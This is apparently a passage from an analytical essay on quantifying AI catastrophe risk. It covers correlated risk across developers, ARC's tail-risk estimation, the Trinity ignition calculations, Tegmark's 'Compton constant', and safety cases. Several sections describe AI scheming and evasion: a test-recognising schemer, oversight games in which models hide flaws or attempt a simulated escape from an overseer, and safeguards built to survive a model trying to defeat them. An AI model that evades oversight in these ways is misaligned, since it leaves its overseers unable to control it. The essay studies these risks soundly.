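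For Ben, the first model to pass has a 0.6% probability (0.005/0.86) of being dangerous, however many models failed before it. For Carla, one failure and one pass cancel out, so if the first model fails and the second passes, she is back at 5%. If two models fail before the third passes, she should be 32% confident that the third is dangerous. Ben can keep drawing seeds, but Carla should change the configuration. A laboratory that reports only the successful test leaves out the number of failures, which Carla needs to know.

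The failure rate alone will not easily show which of them is right, because Ben expects 14% of models to fail, most of them through false alarms, and Carla expects 10% if the configuration is safe. Examining the failed models more carefully would help more, because one confirmed dangerous model and one confirmed harmless model from the same configuration would refute Carla's view.

### Several developers with similar methods

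Suppose ten companies each do one training run, and each run has a 5% probability of producing a dangerous model. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one model is dangerous is about 40%. If the risk comes entirely from a possible flaw in a method they all use, that probability is only 5%. But all ten models are dangerous if the flaw exists.

Which situation is worse depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If one dangerous model is enough to cause it, similar methods are safer. If harmless models could help contain dangerous ones, so that a catastrophe requires more than half of the ten to be dangerous, independence is far safer. The probability of six or more dangerous models is about three in a million if the models are independent, compared with 5% if any flaw would be shared by all ten.

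Similarity also affects how companies should respond to one another's accidents. If one company discovers that its model is dangerous, Ben has no reason to worry more about the other nine, but Carla should want all of them to stop. Real developers are probably somewhere between these two cases. They use similar learning algorithms but different data and rewards, and AI safety researchers disagree about how alike the resulting models' motives would be.

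### What small runs are worth

A laboratory can do small runs before a large one to find out whether the configuration is dangerous. Suppose a harmless large run would earn $1 billion and a dangerous one would cost $9 billion. If the probability of D is p, the expected profit in billions is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

At 5% the expected profit is $500 million, so Ben, Ana and Carla would all go ahead. Now suppose that small runs could reveal the share of dangerous seeds, and that this share is the same at both sizes.

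- Ben would pay nothing for them, because he already believes that the share is 5%.
- Ana would go ahead if the share turned out to be 1%, for an expected profit of $900 million, and cancel if it was 21%. Her expected profit rises to 0.8 × $900 million, or $720 million, so the information is worth up to $220 million.
- Carla would cancel if the small runs were dangerous. She has a 95% probability of earning $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing, so the information is worth up to $450 million.

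On Carla's view, one small run is enough as long as its outcome is visible. Ana would need about twenty small runs to distinguish 1% from 21% fairly reliably. Ben should spend his money on testing the finished large model instead, since he thinks the outcome for each seed is a separate matter of chance. If the danger appears only at large scale, small runs are much less informative for Ana and Carla too, and could mislead them by showing no danger.

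### Random models and random inputs

A probability that a run will produce a dangerous model is different from a probability that a finished model will misbehave on a random input. For the second kind, the weights stay fixed and somebody specifies a process that draws the inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines it as follows. Let M(x) be the action that model M suggests for input x, and let C be a detector that equals 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is

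P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a stated distribution of inputs.

Confusing the two kinds can lead to large errors. Suppose 5% of seeds produce a model that misbehaves on one input in 1,000, and the rest produce models that never misbehave. A random input to a random model then has a 1 in 20,000 probability of causing misbehavior. If a company treats 10,000 uses of its model as independent risks of that size, it will calculate a 39% probability that the model misbehaves at least once. The correct probability is about 5%, because all the uses depend on the same seed, and a bad model would almost certainly misbehave at least once in 10,000 uses.

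The probability over inputs is often much easier to measure, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one. Sampling still misses very rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a test of a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of showing no failures, but a billion uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to estimate such probabilities from the network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes failure. Suppose C raises an alarm only if 20 internal features are strongly active at once. If each is strongly active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. This estimate again depends on independence. A model that deliberately caused harm might activate all 20 features together, and the probability could then be as high as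 1%.

One proposed method approximates the activations in each layer with a multivariate normal distribution and uses it to calculate the distribution for the next layer. In experiments, such methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, which draws risky inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

Better estimates might help expose a schemer. Even one that recognised tests almost perfectly might slip once in a trillion cases and take a catastrophic action, which a harmless model would practically never do by accident. But the Center does not yet know how to build a detector C that is reliable enough, and the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those in the stated distribution.

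### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

People have tried before to calculate the risk of an unprecedented experiment that could have global consequences. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and start a reaction that spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe found the reaction extremely unlikely.

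Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe a more detailed calculation that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. For each temperature, the three compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which hot electrons would lose energy as X-rays. The reaction can spread only if the release exceeds the loss. They found that the loss was always greater, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

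Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the 1946 report on whether the air might burn estimated it from the size of the nucleus. Experiments in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than estimated. The report did not rule out every other way the air might burn, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis was poor.

The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, and does not appear in this comparison of energies. It was originally a limit on acceptable risk. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculated figure was "slightly less".

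Later writers have changed the odds. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and the newspaper report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* both give one in three million. The historian James Hershberg gives three in ten million in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, a hundred times Hershberg's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal.

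When a professor of radiation physics cited Buck's number, three in a million, in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. If the number was meant as a chance, Bethe was right to reject it. Whether a bomb of a given size ignites the air depends on the properties of nitrogen and radiation, which are the same at every test, so either all such tests would ignite the air or none would.

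The number makes more sense as a credence that the calculation was wrong. Teller seems to have thought of the risk this way. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because it had required physicists to extrapolate further from known facts. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that he had been completely certain before the test, but his certainty could be no better founded than the calculation. If a calculation has a one in 1,000 probability of containing a serious mistake, and ignition has a 1% probability given such a mistake, the probability of ignition is at least one in 100,000, which is more than Compton's limit.

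The Trinity test settled the question for bombs like the first one, but not for larger bombs or underwater tests. A single safe run would reassure Carla in much the same way. Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear lasted throughout the testing programme, as yields grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to 20 megatons. A laboratory that moves to a much larger training run is in a similar position, except that it has no equation for D that compares a gain with a loss.

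### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of the researchers behind *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wants AI companies to calculate a comparable figure, the Compton constant, which he and his colleagues define as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and reports that his own calculations put the probability at 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a standard calculation, the results would create political pressure for safety.

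Engels and colleagues took a first step by having language models play four games in which one model tries to get past another that oversees it. In one game, for example, a model hides a flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. They rated the players as chess organisations do. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

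An overseer whose rating is 400 points lower than its opponent's therefore wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

The paper then considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and so on. It multiplies the success probabilities of the steps to get the probability that the whole chain succeeds. For a final model 400 points above the first in general ability, the best chain's probability of success was 9.4% in a simulated escape, 10.0% in the program game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, and 51.7% in a debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

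Within each game these are ordinary probabilities, because the researchers can play it as often as they like. It is harder to decide which game, if any, resembles the oversight of a future AI system. That uncertainty is epistemic, and playing more rounds does not reduce it. If all companies used the same unrealistic game, their results would agree but might all be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their settings are simplified and that the steps of a real chain may depend on one another.

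Their formula for repeated oversight also fits Ben's view. If the Compton constant is p and a new chain of oversight begins at regular intervals, the formula gives the probability of keeping control through n chains as (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, this probability falls below one half after 14 chains. On Carla's view, it would stay at 95% indefinitely.

### Acting on disputed numbers

The philosopher Huw Price thinks we shouldn't ignore such numbers just because they are disputed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2024) develops an argument from his 2023 preprint with Matthew Connolly that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely disregard it. The crude upper limit he suggests for the acceptable risk of human extinction from AI is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in ten million.

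Price considers the objection that AI risk has no objective probabilities. He replies that the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, had the same problem to a lesser degree, because nobody had run large statistical trials. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated it at about one in 100. Doing nothing is also a choice, so rough and contested estimates are unavoidable when a decision cannot wait.

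This is a good reply to anyone who would treat an unknown probability as zero. It doesn't give a laboratory a number to use, but with a limit of one in ten million that often doesn't matter, since Ben's, Ana's and Carla's probabilities are all far above it. Price recognises that his principle could forbid almost anything if someone merely claims that it could cause a big enough disaster. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

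### What safety cases and rules ask for

Some industries already have numerical limits on risk. According to Engels and colleagues, the United States requires a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. Aircraft fly so many hours that people can compare the aircraft limit with actual accidents. For reactors, engineers rely more on models of how components fail, but they can test many of those components.

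AI developers have begun to write safety cases. OpenAI wrote one for its September run, but a single gap in the network filtering undermined it. Researchers have also proposed safety cases for deploying a powerful model that may be misaligned, based on safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a case, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends combining several methods of control and trying to quantify the probability that they succeed together. As the earlier example of four safeguards showed, that probability depends heavily on whether one failure makes the others more likely.

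Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from systemic risks, which include loss of control. The estimates may be numbers, ranges or words such as "unlikely". This flexibility is sensible where the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. But a regulator can't tell from an estimate for one model how the risk adds up across companies. If ten companies each reported a 5% probability of a dangerous model, the probability of at least one could be 5% or about 40%, depending on whether the risk came from a flaw they all shared or from ten independently drawn random seeds.
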